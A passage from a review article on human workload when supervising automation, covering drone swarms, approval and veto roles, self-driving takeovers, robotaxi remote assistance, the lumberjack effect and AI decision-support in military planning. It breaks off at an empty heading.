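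The formula also leaves out the time spent watching. It fits machines that signal when they need help, but a supervisor must also notice the ones that fail without signalling. Suppose the operator glances at each drone for five seconds in every minute that it flies alone. That adds 40 seconds per drone to each 10-minute cycle, so each drone takes 2 minutes 40 seconds of the operator's time. Even with perfect timing and no awareness to rebuild, the limit falls from five drones to three.

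The number of machines also often changes during a shift. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. Compared with when the number of drones stayed the same from one clip to the next, people tended to rate their workload the same or higher after a small decrease, and the same or lower after a small increase. These differences disappeared when the number changed by more, but large increases made people less accurate.

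The effects were modest, and noticing that a drone has vanished is only a small part of supervising a fleet. Still, taking a few drones away from a struggling operator may not help immediately.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The formula suggests that one person could not supervise a hundred robots. The roboticist Julie Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research, workload rose with the number of ground robots and performance often fell. Adams then helped run the best-known field test of this kind of supervision, as part of OFFSET, a programme in which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid teams to send swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns.

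In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the person commanding one team's swarm at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days of the exercise, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander issued "tactics", such as surveying a building, instead of steering vehicles, and software could choose which vehicles to send. The robots planned their own routes, and the drones flew back by themselves when they had finished.

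A chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Software used these measurements to estimate workload every five seconds, and the researchers counted estimates of 60 or more as overload. The estimates averaged about 47 across 12 shifts. Roughly 3% of the 12,181 estimates reached overload, and none was low enough to count as underload.

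Overload came in bursts. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team tried to launch all 91 physical vehicles at once. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift. Both the peak and the longest spell of overload came while the commander was rebuilding awareness of the vehicles. At the peak, the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their jobs or been knocked out of the exercise. During the longest spell, which lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, the commander was establishing how many vehicles were still active.

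The mission plan that day opened with eight tactics, each covering many vehicles. The commander was therefore looking after about eight groups, and the formula should count groups too. A swarm can grow without adding to the commander's work as long as the extra robots join existing groups and solve their own problems. When robots can't solve their own problems, as with the blocked vehicles, the commander's work increases.

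The researchers answer their title's question with a confident yes, and the missions did get done, but a few things limit how far the result carries:

- There were only two commanders, and both had helped to build the system.
- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with average values from a model. Much of the job was looking.
- Heart rate and breathing respond to stress as well as workload. Just before the visitors' shift, the commander rated their own stress at the maximum.
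- The commanders' own workload ratings averaged 33, well below the software's estimates.

"A single human" also leaves out the many people who changed batteries, kept watch for safety and walked through the launch area to "revive" drones. Adams and colleagues demonstrated that one trained person can command a large swarm with the support of a crew. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team split its human work into five roles, including a commander who set the objectives and a separate operator who turned them into instructions for the swarm.

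### Approval compared with veto

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, put the same people in both roles. They analysed results from 41 participants, with an average age of 24, of whom about half had never flown a drone. Each person watched video from four simulated drones that flew themselves over desert towns, and had to mark soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral and then choose a safe route for a convoy. Everyone flew four missions of five minutes, each with a different division of labour:

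- **Manual.** The software photographed a soldier and the person chose the label.
- **Advice.** The software suggested a label, but the person still had to select one.
- **Approval.** The software filled in the label and the person confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto.** The software filled in and confirmed the label, and the person could change it afterwards. This is the valve with the chime.

| | Manual | Advice | Approval | Veto |
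|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score (0 to 100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose the wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Approval and veto both did significantly better than manual and advice on accuracy, workload and stress, but did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three. Removing the need to confirm every label reduced workload by only about one and a half points, perhaps because many people went on checking the labels anyway.

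People's performance differed between roles when the software was wrong. In every mission the software overlooked two soldiers, and in the three missions where it offered labels, it also got two labels wrong. People left more of the wrong labels uncorrected as the software's authority increased, with the most left under veto. They also found fewer of the overlooked soldiers under veto than under any other arrangement, including manual.

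This did not show in overall accuracy because the software was usually right. By the paper's count, it would have labelled about 22 of 26 soldiers (85%) correctly with nobody watching. A supervisor could add only a few points, and the average score is a poor measure of whether they would catch the one error that matters.

Five minutes is also much too short for the usual vigilance decrement to appear, so veto might do worse over a long shift than it did here. But approval also deteriorates in its own way, as the studies of permission prompts found, so a longer experiment could lower performance under both.

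### Watching a car drive itself

Many drivers now work on the loop. A partly automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found that supervising a partially automated car was, on average, about as much mental work as driving manually. The difference in mental workload was 0.04 on a standardised scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, with a plausible range from 0.08 in one direction to 0.15 in the other.

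The measures behind the average disagree somewhat. Drivers' reaction times to an extra signal suggested slightly more workload with automation. Their own ratings tended to show the opposite, and in studies that gave them a side task in both modes, they rated manual driving as clearly harder. Studies with no significant result also seem less likely to have been published. Since the published studies already show almost no difference in workload, a large hidden one is improbable.

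Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on. The difference was 0.51 and appeared both on real roads and in simulators, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias. Overall, drivers also did slightly more side tasks, such as using a phone, but that result depended on three simulator samples, and the studies on real roads showed no clear change.

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), an older review, seems to disagree. Average self-rated workload was 43.5% in manual driving, 38.6% with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and 22.7% in highly automated driving. The review relied largely on simulators and on drivers' own ratings. More importantly, highly automated driving, as the review defines it, lets drivers stop watching the road continuously, and these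 drivers completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car display as manual drivers did. Judging by the two reviews, much of the drop in workload seems to come from being allowed to stop supervising.

What people do when automation lightens their workload also matters. De Winter and colleagues found that drivers of automated cars could notice more of their surroundings than manual drivers if someone asked them to look or they had a reason to, but noticed less when they turned to other tasks.

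### Looking without acting

Drivers can also look straight at a hazard and do nothing. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes on a test track. Then the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

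The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but this did not prevent the crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had not understood they needed to act, because half an hour of faultless automated driving had led them to expect the car to deal with the object.

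A supervisor has to decide that a machine is wrong before overruling it, and each correct action the machine takes makes that a little harder to believe. The driver of an ordinary car never faces this decision, because the car won't brake on its own. In the valve example, an operator who has heard the chime 500 times and found 500 good closures will probably assume the next one is good too, even while reading a gauge that shows it isn't.

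Long periods without acting also weaken the skills needed to take over. Hussein and Abbass describe people in this position as observers rather than supervisors, much less able to correct a failure, and link permanently high automation to long-term skill loss. Young and Stanton inferred that drivers' capacity shrinks when they are underloaded, which would add to the problem.

Checking that the supervisor is present, for example by requiring a hand on the wheel or a click every few minutes, solves none of these problems. Planted failures are a better test, as they are for approvers, and they also give the supervisor some practice in stepping in. They have to look real to the supervisor and be harmless if nobody reacts, which is much easier to arrange in a simulator than on a road.

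## Fully autonomous operation: rare interventions and return to manual control

If people are poor at watching a reliable machine for rare faults, a designer can make it fully autonomous so that nobody has to watch it. But the work that remains for people tends to be the hard part.

### What is left to do

People still have four jobs when the software runs fully autonomously. An engineer sets its limits, including the conditions in which it must not run at all. A technician handles exceptions, which are cases the software flags as beyond its capability and passes on. Someone has to take over when the automation fails, possibly without warning, and someone reviews the log.

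The engineer and the reviewer can mostly choose when to work, so these jobs rarely overload anyone. But if the engineer sets the limit too high, no operator is there to question it, and the reviewer may be the first person to notice.

Exceptions and takeovers happen whether or not anyone is ready for them. Suppose an operator in a manual plant makes 20 valve adjustments an hour at a minute each, which is 33% utilisation. After automation, an on-call technician handles one fault every ten nights and spends 40 minutes fixing it. Over ten eight-hour nights, that is 40 minutes of work in 4,800, or less than 1%. But when the fault occurs, the tank will reach its limit in 10 minutes, and finding the stuck valve and closing a backup by hand takes 15, which is 150% of the time available. Automation has cut the average load about fortyfold but created a peak that the technician cannot handle.

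### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation leaves the hard tasks to people. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave operators the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and nobody may have thought much about how to support operators in doing them.

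Taking over manual control requires skills, such as fine timing, that fade without practice. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting with few actions, while beginners overshoot the target and have to correct repeatedly. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the plant like a beginner, and correcting their own overshoots adds to their workload.

Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades when they rarely control it. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

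The person taking over also needs to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time and has to decide quickly with very little information. Since a takeover usually means something is wrong, that person needs more skill and less other work than usual.

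Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast things go wrong. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is enough. When a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. When a failure unfolds less quickly but still leaves too little time to work out the cause, heavily rehearsed actions can give the operator more time.

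Bainbridge also wanted automation to fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a slow leak hides it until compensation no longer works, and the operator has to take over when the fault is already well advanced. In the valve example, the software could raise an alarm when it adjusts the valve unusually often, even if the pressure still looks normal.

### Loss of manual skill

Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is not possible. Even well-trained operators will meet faults that their trainers did not foresee, so training should teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

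Later evidence suggests that hand skills may last better than Bainbridge feared, while thinking skills may last less well. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their instrument scanning and aircraft control had held up fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small, and airline pilots get regular simulator checks that plant technicians may not.

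Skill may also fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy. Doctors working without the software found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in who had the unassisted procedure could explain part of the drop. Any real loss of skill would leave doctors less able to spot growths when the software is unavailable.

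### The half-minute after a switch

Switching between automated and manual control impairs even a practised person's performance. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, ran three experiments with 40 participants each, using a NASA test program. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges, managing fuel tanks and answering radio calls. The evidence on switching comes from the second and third experiments, in which software sometimes did the tracking.

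In the third experiment, participants rated their workload at about 37% when the software did the tracking and 51% when they did it themselves. But their pupils, which widen with mental effort, were larger just after a switch between manual and automatic control than just before it. The difference appeared in comparisons of 5, 15 and 30 seconds on either side of the switch, but not at 60 seconds. Rowan concluded that workload can stay raised for up to 30 seconds, even when the switch gives the person less to do.

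Performance around the switch did not change measurably, so participants apparently coped by working harder. Pupils also widen in response to surprise, so part of the effect may be a reaction to the alert. More worryingly, 15 of the 40 participants did not immediately notice that automatic tracking had begun, despite extra training and six cues on the display and through the speakers. Designers of software that changes its level of automation according to the person's load have to account for these effects at every change.

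These participants were already at the controls and the handovers were harmless, so half a minute is closer to the minimum than to the typical time for a technician who has been asleep.

### How long drivers need to take the wheel

Researchers have timed handovers most closely in cars. *Takeover time* usually means how long a driver takes to resume control after the car requests it. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reviewed earlier experiments and found an average takeover time of about 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 2 seconds.

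Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway and asked them to take over driving when there was no emergency.

| | Median takeover time | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side task | 4.6 s | 2.0 s | 25.8 s |
| With a side task | 6.1 s | 3.2 s | 21.0 s |

These drivers were slower partly because they were under no time pressure. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues likewise found that people took over sooner in urgent situations. They also took over sooner when they were not holding a phone or tablet, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, whereas most real drivers would be facing their first.

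If a designer allowed 6 seconds based on these medians, about half the drivers with side tasks would not yet have taken over. The relevant limit is the time nearly everyone can meet, which is far longer than the median because a few people are very slow. Average takeover times also leave out drivers who never take over, like those in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment who looked at the obstacle and hit it.

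Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over from the automation to steer as steadily as usual. If a car needs its driver back within ten seconds, the driver may be holding the wheel by then but not yet be fully in control.

### Remote assistants for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over. If it gets stuck, it stops and requests help from a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and advises it. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* that, under German law, the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state by itself and nothing the assistant does may be time-critical, so the assistant handles exceptions but is never the emergency backup.

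Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, disclosed its staffing in February 2026 after a senator pressed it at a congressional hearing. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Roughly half of the assistants were in the Philippines. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade report, gives comparable figures for two Chinese companies.

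| Company | Vehicles per assistant |
|---|---|
| Waymo | About 43 |
| WeRide | 40 in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier; 3 in Saudi Arabia |
| Pony.ai | 20 |

The ratios are not strictly comparable. Dividing Waymo's whole fleet by its staff on duty ignores cars that are parked or charging, so each assistant probably covers fewer than 43 moving cars. The 70 staff on duty also include a US team that deals with collisions, police and regulators. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas with Waymo service by September and noted that the company was not publishing its fleet sizes, so the ratio may have changed since February. WeRide's Saudi figure suggests that the ratio depends as much on where the cars operate as on the software.

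The requests concern situations that a person can usually judge at a glance. A Waymo car might ask whether to abandon a blocked lane or how to treat an unexpected construction zone, and its software can reject the advice. Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* reports that Tesla lists road closures, emergency scenes and confused traffic, though its service also used human drivers in the cars. Waymo did not disclose in February how often its cars ask for help, so outsiders cannot work out how busy the assistants are.

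Schrank and colleagues report detailed response times from a simulator. They recruited 34 people with the engineering qualifications that German law requires and gave them three kinds of request. One car had stopped at a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings, another was stuck behind a parked vehicle, and a third had reached a closed road. In some trials participants also did a memory task that stood in for other duties.

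On average, participants accepted a request after 5.9 to 7.6 seconds, depending on the condition, with standard deviations of 1.8 to 4.6 seconds. Resolving it took another 29 to 54 seconds on average, with standard deviations of 8 to 17 seconds. The puddle was quickest to resolve because it needed only a clearance to drive on. Resolution took about 7 seconds longer with the harder memory task than with the easier one, but neither differed significantly from having no memory task. Participants knew that a request would come within about half a minute, so an assistant halfway through a quiet night shift would probably take longer to notice one.

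A case took about 50 seconds on average from the car's request to its solution. If there were 43 cars per assistant and each requested help once an hour, an assistant would be busy for 43 × 50 = 2,150 seconds of every 3,600, or about 60% of the time. With 70 assistants sharing one queue, somebody would nearly always be free, so ordinary random bursts would cause little delay.

Staffing for the average number of requests leaves a company short of assistants when many cars need help for the same reason. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left groups of Waymo cars standing at intersections, and the rise in requests overwhelmed the company's assistants. On the same assumptions, if 1,000 cars asked for help at once, each of the 70 assistants would have about 14 cases and the last cars would wait about 12 minutes. One car may be able to stop safely in a side street, but a dozen stopped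 at an intersection block other traffic.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's argument implies that the more a machine has been doing, the worse people should cope when it fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested this with a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

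The degree of automation has no common unit, so they ranked the systems within each experiment. Doing a task by hand ranked 0. A system ranked higher if it had more authority within a stage, covered a later stage of the task, or did both. This method cannot rank a system with high authority over an early stage against one with low authority over a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments required such a comparison.

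They ranked the results as well. If people did significantly better with one system than with another, it got a higher rank for performance, and if the difference was not significant the two tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two sets of ranks, for each experiment. It compares every possible pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

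If an experiment has three systems and performance improves with each step up in automation, all three pairs of systems rank the same way on both, so τ = 3/3 = 1. If one pair is reversed, τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If the most automated system outperforms the other two and those tie, τ with a correction for ties is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82.

Finally, they averaged the correlations across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | *p* |
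|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Side tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +.291 | .042 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

With more automation, people performed better while the automation worked, but they did worse when they had to take the task back, and they tended to know less about what was going on. Wickens named this the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

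The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the other results are less certain than the signs in the table suggest. The workload result just misses the usual threshold for significance, and workload was lower with more automation in six experiments, no different in four and higher in two. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the *p* values, leaving only routine performance below .05. The correlations are based on ranks, so they measure how consistently performance dropped after a failure but not how far.

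### The boundary between analysis and choice

Onnasch and colleagues then found that the damage starts between software that analyses information and software that chooses an action. In the valve example, a display that forecasts when the tank will pass its limit falls before that point, and a message recommending that the operator shut the valve falls after it.

In the six experiments that compared systems on both sides of this boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to .68, and the correlation with performance after a return to manual control fell to −.90. The researchers attributed this to people keeping a better understanding of the situation when they have to choose actions themselves. They advised designers to keep people involved in deciding and acting wherever a takeover would matter. They also rejected the rule that a medium degree of automation is best, since each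 increase seemed to have some drawback.

The −.90 is based on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control, and Manzey, Onnasch and the same third colleague ran both. The researchers also looked for the boundary after seeing the overall results, which makes it easier to find a pattern that is partly due to chance.

In one of the 18 experiments, the harm also appeared at a different stage of automation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task with different parts automated. Automating the execution of actions helped most in normal operation but harmed recovery after a failure. When software selected the option, workload was lower and situation awareness higher, although performance improved only slightly. A designer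 can reasonably treat the boundary as a warning to test recovery with particular care once software starts recommending actions, but it is too weak to settle a design by itself.

### The dispute over complex workplaces

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, mostly on tasks that a person can learn in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a 2018 reply to a paper by Kaber, that the results do not carry over to control rooms and cockpits. They pointed to the four experiments with military staff, air traffic controllers or airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured recovery after a failure, and it found no effect.

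They also cited attempts to use levels of automation at work. Several airlines had written rules defining fixed levels for the flight deck. But pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways that cannot be ranked on a single scale, and the airlines went back to letting them choose whichever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

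According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber agreed that experiments gave conflicting results and that the models were imprecise, but considered the models handy and the best that researchers could offer designers until something replaced them. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, proposed adding detail to the models by describing how people actually respond to each level, and gave the standard levels for automated cars as an example of a scheme to develop further. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that after 65 years the problem was probably the concept itself, which finer divisions would not fix.

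Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear control-room simulator with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. They found no effect on workload or on how crews dealt with failures.

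Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. The automation, a computerised procedure system that helped crews run tests on the plant, never failed. Instead, a valve did not close, and the crews still had their software to help them deal with it. The awareness questions covered which readings were important but not what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real difference, and it did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure. The operators reported more trouble staying in touch with the process as automation increased.

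The objection about the type of failure is the most serious. An operator is in a much better position when a valve sticks and the software keeps working than when the software has just given a wrong instruction, and the lumberjack effect concerns the second case. The experiment is still useful evidence that more automation need not harm professionals when the plant fails and the software does not, which is common in real control rooms, but it does not show what happens when the software is at fault.

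A later laboratory test supports part of the original claim. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, asked 204 students to keep simulated aircraft apart. For half the students, software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided what to do. For the other half, software resolved the conflicts by moving one aircraft higher. In both groups, the software missed 6 of 30 conflicts, which the student had to find and resolve.

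Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts the software had missed. They resolved about as many as the other students did and rated their workload only slightly lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A 12-second delay is harmless if the aircraft are minutes apart but could be fatal if they are closer, so its importance depends on the workplace.

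When students rated their workload above their own average, they were less likely to notice the next conflict the automation missed, whichever version they had. That fits Bainbridge's point that a person taking over needs less to do than usual. But the students saw a failure roughly every 15 minutes, far more often than anyone supervising a mature system would, and frequent failures keep people alert.

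Nobody in this exchange has yet reported the experiment that would settle it, in which professionals use realistic automation that itself goes wrong. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, described plans for a similar experiment on a compact reactor simulator, in which automatic systems work against each other or keep running beyond their limits. The plan is to test operators one at a time, which would make it easier to recruit enough of them but would leave out colleagues who might notice the problem first.

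## How decision-support software removes work and adds work

The experiments on failed automation give designers a reason to leave decisions with people. Those people may still need help with hard cases or when time is short, and decision-support software can provide it without taking over. The software lowers their workload only if it removes more work than it adds.

### The work on each side

Suppose the pressure in the tank is climbing and the operator has to find out why. Without a tool, the operator searches several screens for the right readings, calculates how fast the pressure is rising, remembers what it was ten minutes ago and thinks of possible responses. Software can do all of this. In return, the operator has to:

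- read the software's output;
- judge whether to trust it;
- correct it when it is wrong;
- switch between its window and the plant displays;
- wait while it runs.

Waiting for software to finish takes attention. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use AI agents daily and often wait between a few seconds and several minutes for a result. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, although most found its running log hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work and tended to stay on it longer than they intended.

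The researchers then built an assistant that appeared beside the agent's window, pointed out decisions the agent had made and suggested what to consider next. The 16 people who tested it spent less time away from the task and felt less scattered, but rated their mental workload higher. They welcomed some of the extra thinking. The rest went into interpreting suggestions and relating them to what the agent was doing.

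Someone who uses several tools may also have to reconcile conflicting information from them. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US Army, calls for better ways to evaluate cockpits that combine several aids, so that pilots get less conflicting information.

### When checking pays for itself

A simple condition captures most of this trade. Let *U* be the time a task takes unaided, *V* the time to get the tool's output and check it, *e* the share of outputs that are wrong, and *R* the time to repair a wrong one. The tool saves time on average if

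*V* + *eR* < *U*

Suppose an operator needs 10 minutes to diagnose a pressure fault alone. The software's diagnosis takes 3 minutes to check and is wrong 20% of the time, in which case the operator has to diagnose the fault alone after all. The average is then 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 minutes. If checking took 9 minutes, because the operator had to go through nearly all the same readings, the average would be 11 minutes, a minute longer than working alone. In this example, the software saves time only if a check takes less than 8 minutes.

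Checking an answer is quick when a right one is easy to recognise, such as a drone route that avoids a no-fly zone, but slow when the only way to check is to work out the answer again.

A tool that shortens the average time can also make the operator miss a deadline. When the diagnosis is wrong, the operator spends 3 minutes checking it and 10 more starting again, a total of 13 minutes compared with 10 when working alone. The tool halves the average time, but if the tank will reach its limit in 12 minutes, using the tool makes the operator too late in one case out of five.

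The condition also assumes that the check finds every error. Skipped checks and hurried approvals both look like time saved, so a fair comparison has to measure decision quality as well as time.

### A clearer picture for Navy commanders

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's system recorded it climbing. A congressional investigation suggested that stress may have contributed, and the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

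*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display developed under TADMUS. In earlier tests, experienced officers using standard equipment had mixed up contact numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered aircraft as descending when they were climbing. Some also kept their first judgement of a threat regardless of what they learned later.

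With the new display, officers had much less to remember. It showed each aircraft's past height and distance, a timeline of the responses that Navy doctrine called for, and the evidence for and against the current threat assessment. The designers left as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

Eight expert teams each worked through two simulated peacekeeping scenarios with the decision-support display and two without. The scenarios packed many ambiguous aircraft into a short time. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they exchanged a smaller amount of basic sensor data by voice.

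Teams using the tool still had to match one screen to another, because the researchers had not linked the new display to the existing map. They needed just as many messages to clarify where a contact was. The officers asked for a link between the two, and the next version included one.

Morrison and colleagues conclude that workload fell, but they infer this from better performance and less talking, not from workload ratings. The inference is plausible, because a commander who can see an aircraft's height history does not have to remember it or ask. The experiment used eight teams and tested several display parts together, so it can't show which part helped most.

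### More performance for the effort

A tool can be worth having even if it doesn't reduce workload. Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, argue that designers should ask how much performance people get for their effort. In their study, two teams of 14 US soldiers each completed ten simulated combat missions with crewed and robotic vehicles. In half the missions, software alerted the soldiers when swapping tasks might help and let them hand tasks to one another.

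The researchers converted performance, based on how quickly the team finished, and each person's workload rating into standard scores, which count how many standard deviations a value lies from the average. Then they subtracted:

efficiency = standardised performance − standardised workload

A soldier whose team performed 0.5 standard deviations better than average, and whose workload was 0.2 standard deviations above average, would have an efficiency score of 0.3. Efficiency was significantly higher in missions with the software. It rose from −0.70 to 0.00 in the team whose members knew each other less well, but only from −0.27 to −0.07 in the other team. Software that prompts people to share work may help most when a team hasn't yet learned to do so, but these two teams may also have differed in ways other than familiarity.

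Commanders gained much less than drivers and gunners. Mullins and Fiore had expected a smaller benefit for roles with fewer chances to hand over tasks, and the commander's role, which involves watching the whole squad and directing its moves, may be one of these.

The score can't show whether workload fell, because it also rises when people work harder but their performance improves by more. Mullins and Fiore consider that acceptable, and for a short mission it may be. For someone already close to their limit, the extra effort could use up the capacity they need for the next surprise.

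### Battle plans in under a minute

The US Air Force has reported on both speed and quality in its recent experiments on "courses of action", which are sequences of steps that specify, for example, which aircraft should attack, by which route and with what support. It ran three of these experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, pairing software companies with military battle managers.

DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article from the US military's media service, reports the third. AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met both criteria.

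The checking condition is easy to meet on those figures. If the software takes a minute to run and each failed plan takes a full 19 minutes to replace, the best tool saves time as long as a check takes less than about 17 minutes. At a validity of 70%, the limit would be about 12 minutes. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, reported 70% validity for one algorithm in the second experiment and said a single adjustment would have raised it above 90%.

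The human figure of 48% may be unusually low. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the scenario spanned several services and was one that Air Force training doesn't usually cover. The 97% is for the best of several tools, and it describes the plans the software produced, not the ones officers chose after reviewing them. The Air Force published no workload measurements. One participant described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point, so people may routinely have to repair the software's plans.

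Decision-support software can also produce invented outputs. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported some in the Air Force's tests, though the officer in charge said the team saw none in the third experiment.

The second experiment shows how easily a tool can produce more options than anyone can read. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human teams. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the roughly 300 solutions per problem would need 50 minutes per problem, so software has to shorten the list first. The officer then chooses from what the software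 has kept, much like the valve operator whose software discards sensor readings.

Air Force researcher Elizabeth Frost told the Dayton Daily News that average decision time fell sevenfold in the first experiment (*Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*). She also expects people and machines together to outperform either alone, but the published figures do not test this. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Frost on a later experiment, saying that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources, but gives no measurements. Decisions were also faster in a larger test in May 2026, according to Host's *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (2026), but the analysis was still under way in July.

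### Lighter work without better results

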